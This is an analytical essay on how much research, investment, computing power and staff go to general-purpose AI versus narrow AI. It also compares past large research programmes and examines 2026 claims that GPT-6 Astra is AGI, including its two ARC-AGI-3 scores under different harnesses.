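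Jurgens attributes the move to general machine-learning venues more to changing publication habits than to changing topics. Citations are a plausible motive, since a paper at such a venue is estimated to receive 75 to 118 per cent more of them than it would have received at a language venue. These moves slightly complicate the paper counts. Khanbayov and Kurban count papers from five conferences, which include ACL and NeurIPS but not EMNLP. A researcher who switches from ACL to NeurIPS therefore leaves their total unchanged, while one who switches from EMNLP to NeurIPS adds a language paper to it without any increase in language research. Such moves were too gradual to explain all of the rise from 4 to 19 per cent in three years, but they may account for some of it.

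In Jurgens's data, an LLM classified which papers were about language. In a check of 402 papers by hand, about a fifth of those the LLM had accepted from general machine-learning venues did not belong. Most of these were papers on a general technique that used an LLM as the test case, and people reading the abstracts could reasonably disagree about whether that is research on LLMs.

All these counts give universities more weight than companies. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, tracked preprints, which are papers that researchers post online without waiting for a journal or conference to accept them. The number of preprints in the AI category of the main preprint server rose from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025, and academic institutions still wrote the largest share. Companies build the most capable models but don't have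 to publish how they do it. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on a model and publishes one report about it adds as much to the total as a graduate student who publishes one paper.

### Investment

General systems account for a much larger share of investment than of papers. According to Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026, private investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, to $344.7 billion. Generative AI companies received $170.9 billion of this, just under half, and more than three times what they received the year before. Investment in other AI companies also grew, from at least $94 billion to $174 billion. These figures cover venture capital, private equity and similar financing for AI companies that have raised over $1.5 million since 2013.

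Generative AI receives half of the money invested in AI but makes up a far smaller share of newly funded companies. Of the 3,499 AI companies that received their first funding in 2025, only 311, or about 9 per cent, were in generative AI. The two shares describe different groups, since most of the money went to companies that already had investors, but the gap between them comes mainly from a few very large deals. Of the more than 5,500 financing rounds in 2025, 28 were for more than a billion dollars. OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion round, equal to nearly a quarter of the year's investment in generative AI.

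Counting that half as spending on AGI would overstate AGI's share. Investors in generative AI may be paying for a music generator or for software that makes slides, and a company selling such products may have no interest in general intelligence. The category also leaves out some work that does aim at AGI, such as the cognitive architectures that Voss and Jovanović favour, but this work receives very little money, so including it would barely reduce the overstatement.

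Stanford HAI also divides the money by purpose. The largest category, at $143.2 billion or about 42 per cent of the total, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. It is probably closer to the building of general-purpose models than "generative AI" is, but it includes data centres that rent their chips to anybody. The narrower fields were all far behind:

- medicine and healthcare, $11.8 billion;
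- self-driving vehicles, $7.9 billion;
- robotics, $7.8 billion;
- marketing and digital advertising, $2.5 billion.

The United States accounted for 96 per cent of investment in generative AI. Generative AI made up 57 per cent of private AI investment there and about 12 per cent in the rest of the world, so the global figure of one half mostly reflects American venture capital.

Investment also differs from spending. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's reading of the company's stock market filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Most of the money investors have given Anthropic has therefore not yet paid for any research.

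The largest omission from the investment figures is what companies spend out of their own profits. Google and Meta do not need venture capital to train a model or improve their advertising, so neither kind of work appears in the $344.7 billion. This spending is larger than the private investment. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put the large cloud companies' expected capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026, including leases on future data centres and the upkeep of old ones. Adding the two totals would count some of the same money several times, because investors give money to OpenAI, which rents computers from a cloud company, which uses the rent to help pay for its data centres.

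### Computing power and the companies that use it

Measuring computing power avoids some of these problems, because a chip can do only one thing at a time. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five large developers used at the end of 2025. All five have publicly said they are aiming for AGI or something like it. The table gives each company's stated aim and the median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measured in Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. The last column assumes a world total equivalent to 16 million H100s.

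| Company | Declared aim | Computing power, December 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "AGI", which its original mission was to make beneficial to everyone | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | "AGI", which Google has named as a goal | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | "powerful AI", its chief executive's preferred term | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | "superintelligence", in the laboratory's own name | 1.00 million | 6% |
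| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | "AGI", which xAI has named as a goal | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | | 6.13 million | 38% |

The declarations are weaker evidence than the estimates. Meta's laboratory was called FAIR and then Meta AI before 2025, so a change of name moved its work into the category of declared superintelligence projects. Meta also hired heavily, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Anthropic's aim is clearer from its plans than from its vocabulary. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) as a business plan centred on recursive self-improvement and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Official industry codes don't help identify such companies. The code on the filing's cover is 7372, which covers prepackaged software of every kind.

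No company publishes a list of its chips, so Epoch AI infers the numbers. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the method for each company. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides that power among the types of chip Nvidia was selling at the time, and converts each type into H100s by the number of operations it can perform per second. As a check, it also makes an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. The two methods give 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100 equivalents.

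The estimate for Google DeepMind involves much more guesswork. Google owned chips equal to about 5 million H100s, of which about 3.4 million were probably up and running. Half served its cloud business, as the company's finance chief has said, and half served Google itself. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research took 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half:

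0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

That gives DeepMind about 1.6 million, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The estimate for Meta's laboratory has a similar weakness, because it relies on an assumption that Epoch AI calls "pretty rough".

The world total is uncertain too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the five companies used 38 per cent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the companies' estimated use comes to 51 per cent. The lower share is more consistent with the estimates for the individual companies, which also centre on a delay of about three months. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half.

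Ranking companies by the computing power they own would give a quite different order. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all they use, so a ranking by ownership would almost leave out two of the three largest developers.

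Some of this computing power goes to serving users rather than to research. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving users and research and training combined. If the other four did the same, research and training at all five would have taken roughly a fifth of the world total. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic seems to have spent more than half of its computing budget on research and training, and the split at the others is less clear. Still, the share of computing power used to develop these systems is probably a good deal lower than 38 per cent.

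Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) so far covers only the largest American developers. It leaves out the projects at Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Chinese laboratories, some of which are close to the leaders in ability, though perhaps not in computing power. Including them would raise the share that goes to general-purpose models, whatever the developers' aims.

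The figures are now a year old, and the share has probably grown. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and both rates continued, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. It does not expect this to happen smoothly, because at some point the two companies could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. So far they have kept up the pace. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a reported $6.8 billion in the whole of 2025. OpenAI has planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

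### The large narrow uses

Cloud customers, including smaller developers of LLMs, rent much of the computing power outside the five developers. But a large amount goes to narrow AI, and the best-documented case is Meta. Its recommender systems choose which posts and advertisements to show each user, making trillions of recommendations a day and supporting an advertising business of more than $200 billion a year. Early in 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending for the year would go to its core business rather than generative AI.

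Epoch AI estimates that Meta's core business used about 48 per cent of the company's running AI chips at the end of 2025. Those chips were equivalent to roughly 830,000 H100s, or 5 per cent of the world total, which is more than SpaceXAI used for everything. Google's advertising business earns about as much as Meta's, so Google's recommender systems may use a comparable amount. Google also runs translation, maps, search and self-driving cars, all of which need machine learning.

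These uses hardly appear in the investment figures, where marketing and digital advertising received less than 1 per cent of the money, because the companies that own advertising AI are rich enough to pay for it themselves. Narrow AI for advertising probably has more computing power than ever, so venture capital is a poor measure of the state of narrow AI.

The division between general and narrow computing is imprecise. Meta's recommender systems are large transformers, so research on LLMs and research on recommendation now share many methods. DeepMind's total includes basic research of all kinds, some of it on narrow problems, and an unknown part of its work supports Google's ordinary products. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not strictly define which uses count as frontier AI.

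The computing figures leave out some narrow AI. Epoch AI counts only chips running in data centres, so its total excludes the computers in self-driving cars and in cameras that check parts on production lines. Each of these computers is small, but there are a great many of them.

Commentators often describe China as more interested in applying AI than in building AGI, but private investment figures are weak evidence for this. Generative AI received $1.5 billion of China's $12.4 billion in private AI investment in 2025. That 12 per cent share was close to Europe's 15 per cent, and the United States was the exception at 57 per cent. Private investment is also a poor guide to China because state-run funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and large companies such as Alibaba develop general-purpose models with their own money.

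China's use of automation is better documented. Chinese factories installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, though many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no AI. Chinese companies have so far earned much less than their American rivals from selling general-purpose models. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and that the Chinese firms earn some of theirs indirectly through cloud services and advertising. These figures don't measure what share of Chinese researchers work on general systems, or what the companies ultimately hope to build.

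### Staff

The number of people would be the most natural measure of research effort, but it has the worst data. According to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic had each grown to thousands of full-time employees by 2025, but still had far fewer than Google DeepMind.

These headcounts are not strictly comparable. Where a large company has an AI division, Epoch AI's database *AI companies* uses that division's staff. OpenAI's total includes lawyers, recruiters and accountants, while the people who do those jobs for DeepMind may work elsewhere in Google. Some of a company's AI researchers may also work outside its AI division.

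A growing part of the workforce does no research. Epoch AI analysed job advertisements and found that sales and related roles had risen within a year from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's openings, and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. Many of these were for technical staff who help customers use the models. Openings reflect whom a company wants to hire next, so the share among existing staff may be lower.

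Jurgens found 320,775 different authors on papers from 23 AI conferences and journals between 2010 and 2026. Every 3,000 researchers at the AGI companies would equal about 1 per cent of that number. The comparison is crude, because many of those authors were students who published once and left, and many company researchers never publish. But it suggests that the five companies have a much smaller share of AI researchers than of computing power and money.

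The table brings the measures together. Where it gives two measures of the same thing, the difference between them roughly shows how much the figures depend on definitions.

| Measure | Share for general systems | Date | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at five conferences, by keyword (Khanbayov and Kurban) | 19% | 2025 | Papers on LLMs without the phrase; unpublished company research; the aim of the work |
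| Papers at the same conferences, as judged by an LLM (from the shares in Xia and colleagues) | about 27% | 2024 | Unpublished company research; the difference between LLMs and other transformers |
| Private investment in generative AI (Stanford HAI) | 50% | 2025 | Companies' internal spending; state funds; the difference between generative and general AI |
| Newly funded companies in generative AI (Stanford HAI) | 9% | 2025 | The size of each company; everything at older companies |
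| Computing power used by five companies with AGI or similar aims (Epoch AI) | about 38%, possibly half | December 2025 | Chinese and smaller developers; chips outside data centres; the difference between research and serving users |
| Staff | no reliable figure | 2025–2026 | A total number of AI researchers; the difference between research and other jobs |

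## Does the size of a dedicated effort predict what it achieves?

The size of an effort is a poor predictor of its results. Of the four large AGI projects on the 2020 list, two now lead the industry, and two closed without building the simulated human brain they were listed for. A tiny field can also grow within a few years, as atomic bomb research did in the 1940s, and an AGI project may depend on inventions by people who had no interest in AGI. Size predicts results best when researchers already know how to use more money to make progress.

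### What became of the projects of 2020

Fitzgerald and colleagues compiled their list before anybody knew the outcomes, which makes it a fairer test than a list of famous successes. But the record of those outcomes is uneven, because the press covers the sale of a company with rich backers and nobody reports when a hobbyist stops updating a GitHub page.

OpenAI and DeepMind did best. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 it used more computing power than any other developer. DeepMind took longer to concentrate on general-purpose models, and its most famous programs, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, were narrow. In 2022 it combined one of its LLMs with a vision network to make Flamingo. According to Clark (2022), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 293*, Flamingo could answer questions about a new image or video after seeing only a few examples. With four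 examples per task, it beat all earlier methods that relied on only a few examples on 16 tasks. The following year Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which was not on the 2020 list.

The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 with about 500 scientists. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023), the project received €607 million of a promised €1 billion and did not produce the simulation. In 2014 Markram and two colleagues cut most of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter. The project did produce an atlas of about 200 brain structures. It also developed personalised brain models, and a trial with 356 epilepsy patients tested whether the models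 could help find where seizures begin.

Opinions of the project depend on which aim people have in mind. An expert panel for the European Commission reached a "strongly positive" conclusion, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. EBRAINS, a research platform, grew out of the project and so has an interest in good reviews. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told Scientific American that he saw only "bits of the brain". Timothy O'Leary, an outsider, doubted that the project would have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, a team may choose its declared aim more to appeal to funders than to describe what it expects to build.

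Blue Brain, Markram's other project, ended in 2024 after almost twenty years. The Swiss institute EPFL ran it, and its page *Blue Brain Project* describes the mission as complete because the team had developed the main algorithms for building faithful digital copies of the brain. Those algorithms fall well short of a working computer simulation of a human brain.

The smaller projects met quite different ends:

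- **Uber AI Labs** had closed before the survey's main data collection began, but still counted as active. Fortune (2020) reports that Uber shut it in May 2020, after the company's rides business had fallen by 80 per cent in April.
- **Vicarious** spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence, according to Clark. It raised $250 million from Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Samsung, as The Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's Intrinsic acquires robotic software firm Vicarious for undisclosed sum* (2022) reports. The buyer, Intrinsic, was a robotics company belonging to Google's parent, Alphabet. Most of the staff who moved went to Intrinsic, while a few researchers joined DeepMind, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*.
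- **Numenta** tries to copy the principles of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and has supported itself by selling machine learning services. Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* reports that it won a $2.7 million grant to turn its founder's theory into software. In 2025 it moved this work to a nonprofit with seven full-time employees, as a company announcement on Business Wire explains, and kept the task of improving deep learning for itself. The nonprofit was still setting goals for its system, Monty, in the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025).
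- **OpenCog** is unfinished. Goertzel and his colleagues have been rewriting it as a new system called Hyperon.

Cyc was the oldest of these projects. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to make expert systems less brittle by having people type in common sense, one fact or rule at a time. He expected the program to eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu, who concludes that Cyc failed after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. By then it contained about 30 million assertions, or roughly 60 per person per working day. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. Lenat worked on Cyc for four decades with steady funding, but that did not make up for a method that required people to write down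 what LLMs now learn from ordinary text.

The list was also a poor guide to who would build general-purpose models. It included three of the five developers whose computing power Epoch AI estimated: OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, the last through a small project called CommAI. The other two did not exist yet. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Fitzgerald and colleagues looked for an AGI project at Alibaba and found none, but Alibaba now makes Qwen, one of the best-known Chinese LLM families.

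Still, size did matter somewhat. Both of the listed projects that went furthest were already in the top size band, and none of the one-person GitHub projects has become a leading developer. But the two brain projects failed despite being large.

### Where the parts of today's models came from

LLMs combine several inventions, and some of the most important came from work on narrow tasks. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, a yearly contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses allowed per photograph, their network missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. They trained it on two Nvidia graphics cards sold for video games. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to neural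 networks. The contest tested a narrow task, but Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades because he wanted to know how brains learn.

The next big step came from machine translation. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and tended to lose information from its beginning. In 2014 researchers in Montreal and Bremen added a mechanism called attention, which let the network draw on whichever original words were relevant to the word it was producing. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which relies on attention throughout and can process all the words of a text in parallel during training. It set a record for translating English into German after three and a half days of training on eight chips. Its inventors also tried it on grammatical analysis and planned to extend it to images and sound, but they did not present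 it as a step towards AGI. Several of them worked at Google Brain, so by the rules of the 2020 survey the transformer did not come from an AGI project.

OpenAI trained the transformer on much broader text. Its first model of this kind, in 2018, learned to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books and then needed a little extra training for each task. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in the user's request, without extra training. OpenAI's researchers had also found that a model's prediction error fell smoothly as they scaled up the model. That gave the company a reason to pay for a larger model before anyone knew exactly what it could do.

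A declared general aim probably mattered most at this stage. Like OpenAI, researchers at Google and elsewhere were training networks on general text before adapting them to particular tasks. But a team that only wanted better translation had little reason to make its network a hundred times larger and train it on text about everything. OpenAI and DeepMind, the two large AGI companies, also contributed a method for training on human preferences. In 2017 their researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make LLMs follow instructions.

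This decisive work was cheap compared with other dedicated efforts. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, put the computing cost of training GPT-3 at about $12 million. The Human Brain Project received roughly fifty times as much. The $12 million leaves out salaries, failed experiments and all the earlier research that others had paid for, so the comparison makes OpenAI's work look cheaper than it was.

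Tracing LLMs back to their origins is also biased, because it picks out only the earlier research that turned out to matter. Researchers publish thousands of AI papers each year, and hardly any lead to anything like the transformer. Narrow research may have contributed so much mainly because there was so much of it. Suppose there are fifty narrow papers for every AGI paper, and each narrow paper is only a tenth as likely to produce a general tool. Narrow research would still produce five times as many such tools. The history is therefore not evidence that narrow work is the more efficient route to general AI, but it does show that counting only dedicated AGI research leaves out much of the research that general systems depend on.

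### Programmes that grew fast and programmes that missed

In 1939 almost nobody was working on an atomic bomb. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, and the American government's first grant for fission research was $6,000. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), and the project tested one in July 1945. The project cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the original estimate, and took 0.4 per cent of the country's gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year. Bomb research's share of physics in 1939 was close to zero, and knowing that share would not have helped anyone predict what a bomb would do to a city.

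The table compares some large programmes, with costs in the money of the time.

| Programme | Years | Cost | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $2.2 billion | Atomic bomb | Achieved in 1945 |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | $19.4 billion | People on the Moon | Achieved in 1969 |
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | Computers that reason and understand what users want | Missed; advances in parallel computing |
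| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | $1.0 billion | Machine intelligence | Missed; several useful narrow systems |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | €607 million | Simulation of the human brain | Missed; brain atlas and research tools |

The Fifth Generation project was an attempt by the Japanese government and computer industry to overtake the West in computing. It employed about 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reprints a New York Times report from June 1992, when the project was winding down. It had missed many of its goals, and the government was offering the software free to anyone. Its technical direction had seemed wise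 in 1982, but the computer industry had since moved in a different direction.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend the project, arguing that it was basic research to benefit the international community and was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the team for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Those are reasonable grounds for calling the research worthwhile, but the project still did not achieve its grand aim. Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said at the time that critics attacked it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

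The American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes its plan as a pyramid. Better chips would make new computer designs possible, those computers would run better AI software, and the software would control a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system. The software was the weakest part. Expert systems that contractors built for one purpose often worked, but nobody managed to combine their abilities in a general shell that could serve any purpose. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, but the navy got two useful planning systems, and research on speech recognition met or exceeded its goals. By some accounts, a program that planned the loading of military transport in the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during the initiative.

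A billion dollars spent on general machine intelligence thus produced mostly narrow successes. Roland and Shiman blame poor coordination as well as the difficulty of the problem. They counted at least eight management schemes in ten years, none of which lasted. DARPA commissioned their history but then withdrew its funding, and they never got full access to its records. Even so, they think the initiative probably spent its money as well as any government research programme.

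Levin and Maas argue that money helps when a problem has a large "surface area", meaning that researchers can divide it into well-defined parts and work on many of them at once. By 1942 physicists could divide the work on the atomic bomb into separate problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives. They could not have done so ten years earlier, and even spending 40 per cent of GDP would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935. On this account, DARPA's mistake in 1983 was to believe that the problem of machine intelligence could already be divided in this way.

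A clear goal also matters. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the atomic bomb and the Moon landing with American research on energy technology, which had cost $118 billion by 2008, compared with $98 billion for Apollo (both in 2008 dollars). Energy research had several aims that sometimes conflicted, including diverse supplies, commercial success and a cleaner environment. AGI research is closer to energy research, because people disagree about what would count as success. LLM developers partly avoided this problem by reducing a measurable quantity, the error in predicting text, and hoping that general ability would follow.

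These cases are all famous, and famous cases mislead by making dedicated efforts look either more or less successful than they usually are. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked, and the Fifth Generation because it frightened American industry before it disappointed. They forget the many programmes that had modest results. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85 per cent of what DARPA attempts fails, though its best-known successes include the network that grew into the internet.

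Cheap successes can mislead in the same way. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the early World Wide Web with almost no financial support while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI. But Berners-Lee had a salary at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the Web relied on the internet, which governments had funded for decades. Thousands of other inexpensive software projects from those years had little effect. Measuring how often dedicated programmes succeed would require a list of them made before their results were known. The list of 72 AGI projects comes close, but it covers a single technology over a few years.

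### Share, probability and effect

Research can matter a lot even if few people work on it, because the size of an effort and the size of its effect can change independently. The numbers in the next table are invented. The expected effect is the probability of success multiplied by the effect of success, in arbitrary units.

| Invented case | Share of research budget | Probability of success | Effect if it succeeds | Expected effect |
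|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow research | 95% | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| General research | 5% | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| General research, harder than it looked | 5% | 0.2% | 1,000 | 2 |
| General research, less useful than it looked | 5% | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| General research, with more money but no better ideas | 30% | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |

General research has the same 5 per cent share in three of these cases, but its expected effect ranges from well above to well below that of narrow research. In the last case, the budget is six times as large but the expected effect is the same, because nobody knows how to use the money. Physicists were in roughly that position with the atomic bomb in 1932.

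An expected effect can also be negative. Suppose that success has a 90 per cent chance of adding 1,000 units and a 10 per cent chance of costing 20,000:

0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 20,000 = −1,100

With a 2 per cent chance of success, the expected effect is then −22. Such a technology would have profound effects, in Baum's sense, but people would have good reason not to build it.

For a similar reason, a group's stated aim of building general AI does not show that it will succeed. The aim may raise the probability of success somewhat, because people seldom build something so difficult by accident, but the method may still not work. Cyc, for example, did not come to learn by reading, even though Lenat sincerely meant it to.

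### When the share does carry information

The share matters first as a way to estimate total resources. Five per cent of a field that spends $1 billion is $50 million, enough to have trained GPT-3 four times. Five per cent of a field that spends $500 billion is $25 billion, so spending can grow rapidly even while the share stays constant or falls. The amount of money greatly affects the chance of success if progress depends on computing power, as it does with scaling, but matters much less if progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

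A small share can also reflect what well-informed people believe. Researchers want to solve problems within their careers and investors want their money back, so both tend to avoid work that looks hopeless. Low investment is therefore some evidence against AGI being both achievable and world-changing. But investors weigh the chance of success multiplied by the profit, so low investment could mean that either is small. For AGI, the field's history of failed promises suggests that it is the chance of success.

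An investor's profit also does not measure the effect on everyone else. Most of the benefits of a scientific advance may go to people who never pay its inventor, and an investor does not bear all the harm of a catastrophe. Even a perfectly rational market could therefore spend little on something with enormous consequences. Before LLMs, stigma also made researchers' choices a less reliable signal of what they believed. A computer scientist who privately thought that AGI was feasible had good reasons to work on something else, or to call the work by another name.

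Changes in funding may be more informative than the share at any one time. Levin and Maas suggest watching the main laboratories, because their staff know things that outsiders do not. If one of these laboratories suddenly seeks and gets far more money, it has probably found a way to use it. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even several billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. Levin and Maas took this as evidence that money and engineering alone could not yet produce AGI. They thought an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, about $80 billion a year, would be beyond the private sector.

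The large cloud companies plan to spend more than eight times that sum on AI in 2026. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, this is considerable evidence that companies have learned how to turn money into more capable systems. It is weaker evidence that more money will be enough for AGI, because much of the spending goes to serving existing customers, and companies may invest heavily just because their rivals do. Levin and Maas acknowledged that insiders can misjudge how close they are, and gave Strategic Computing as an example.

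## Has AGI already been built?

Baum's claim about profound impacts applies only if AGI is built, and in September 2026 two of the AI industry's best-known executives said it already had been. Whether they were right depends on the definition. LLMs have met the loosest definition since about 2023. Nobody has shown that a public model meets the definitions that require human-level ability at nearly everything, and today's models clearly fall short of the economic definition.

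### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people could decide for themselves whether Astra was AGI, and added, "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he called AGI "this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it had not happened that way. He thought that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

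Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI in a post that said "AGI has arrived" (PYMNTS, *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*). OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang had already made such an announcement earlier that year (TechSpot, 2026), using a modest standard for AGI. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

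Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang and Brockman both profit from enthusiasm about Astra, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't show that they are wrong.

The AGI Society, which belongs to the small field that kept the term alive, tried to check them. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, and finds that none of these is generally accepted. Astra's results on recent benchmarks include:

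- 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems;
- 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs;
- 57.2 per cent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many disciplines.

The older proposals were harder to apply. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. The Coffee Test requires a robot, because the machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

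The society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society published its comparison.

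### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the argument about Astra concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then achieve the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had about 500 members of the public play the games, and it scores models by how many actions they need compared with people. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can see at each step.

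With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarized long histories, a step called compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

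The two best scores come from different effort settings, so they are not quite comparable, but the gap is large at every setting. With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost as well at low effort as at high.

OpenAI had investigated the problem in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the same games.

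The harness does not explain all of Astra's success. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from earlier in 2026, both models scored below 0.5 per cent, so even Astra's lower score is a very large improvement.

ARC Prize now reports both scores, but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead recommend testing a whole system together with its built-in tools, though they admit that this is a little like concluding that people become more intelligent when someone hands them a calculator. But preserved reasoning is less of an outside aid than a calculator, and the human testers could remember what they had just been thinking. The higher score is probably the better guide to the system that people actually use.

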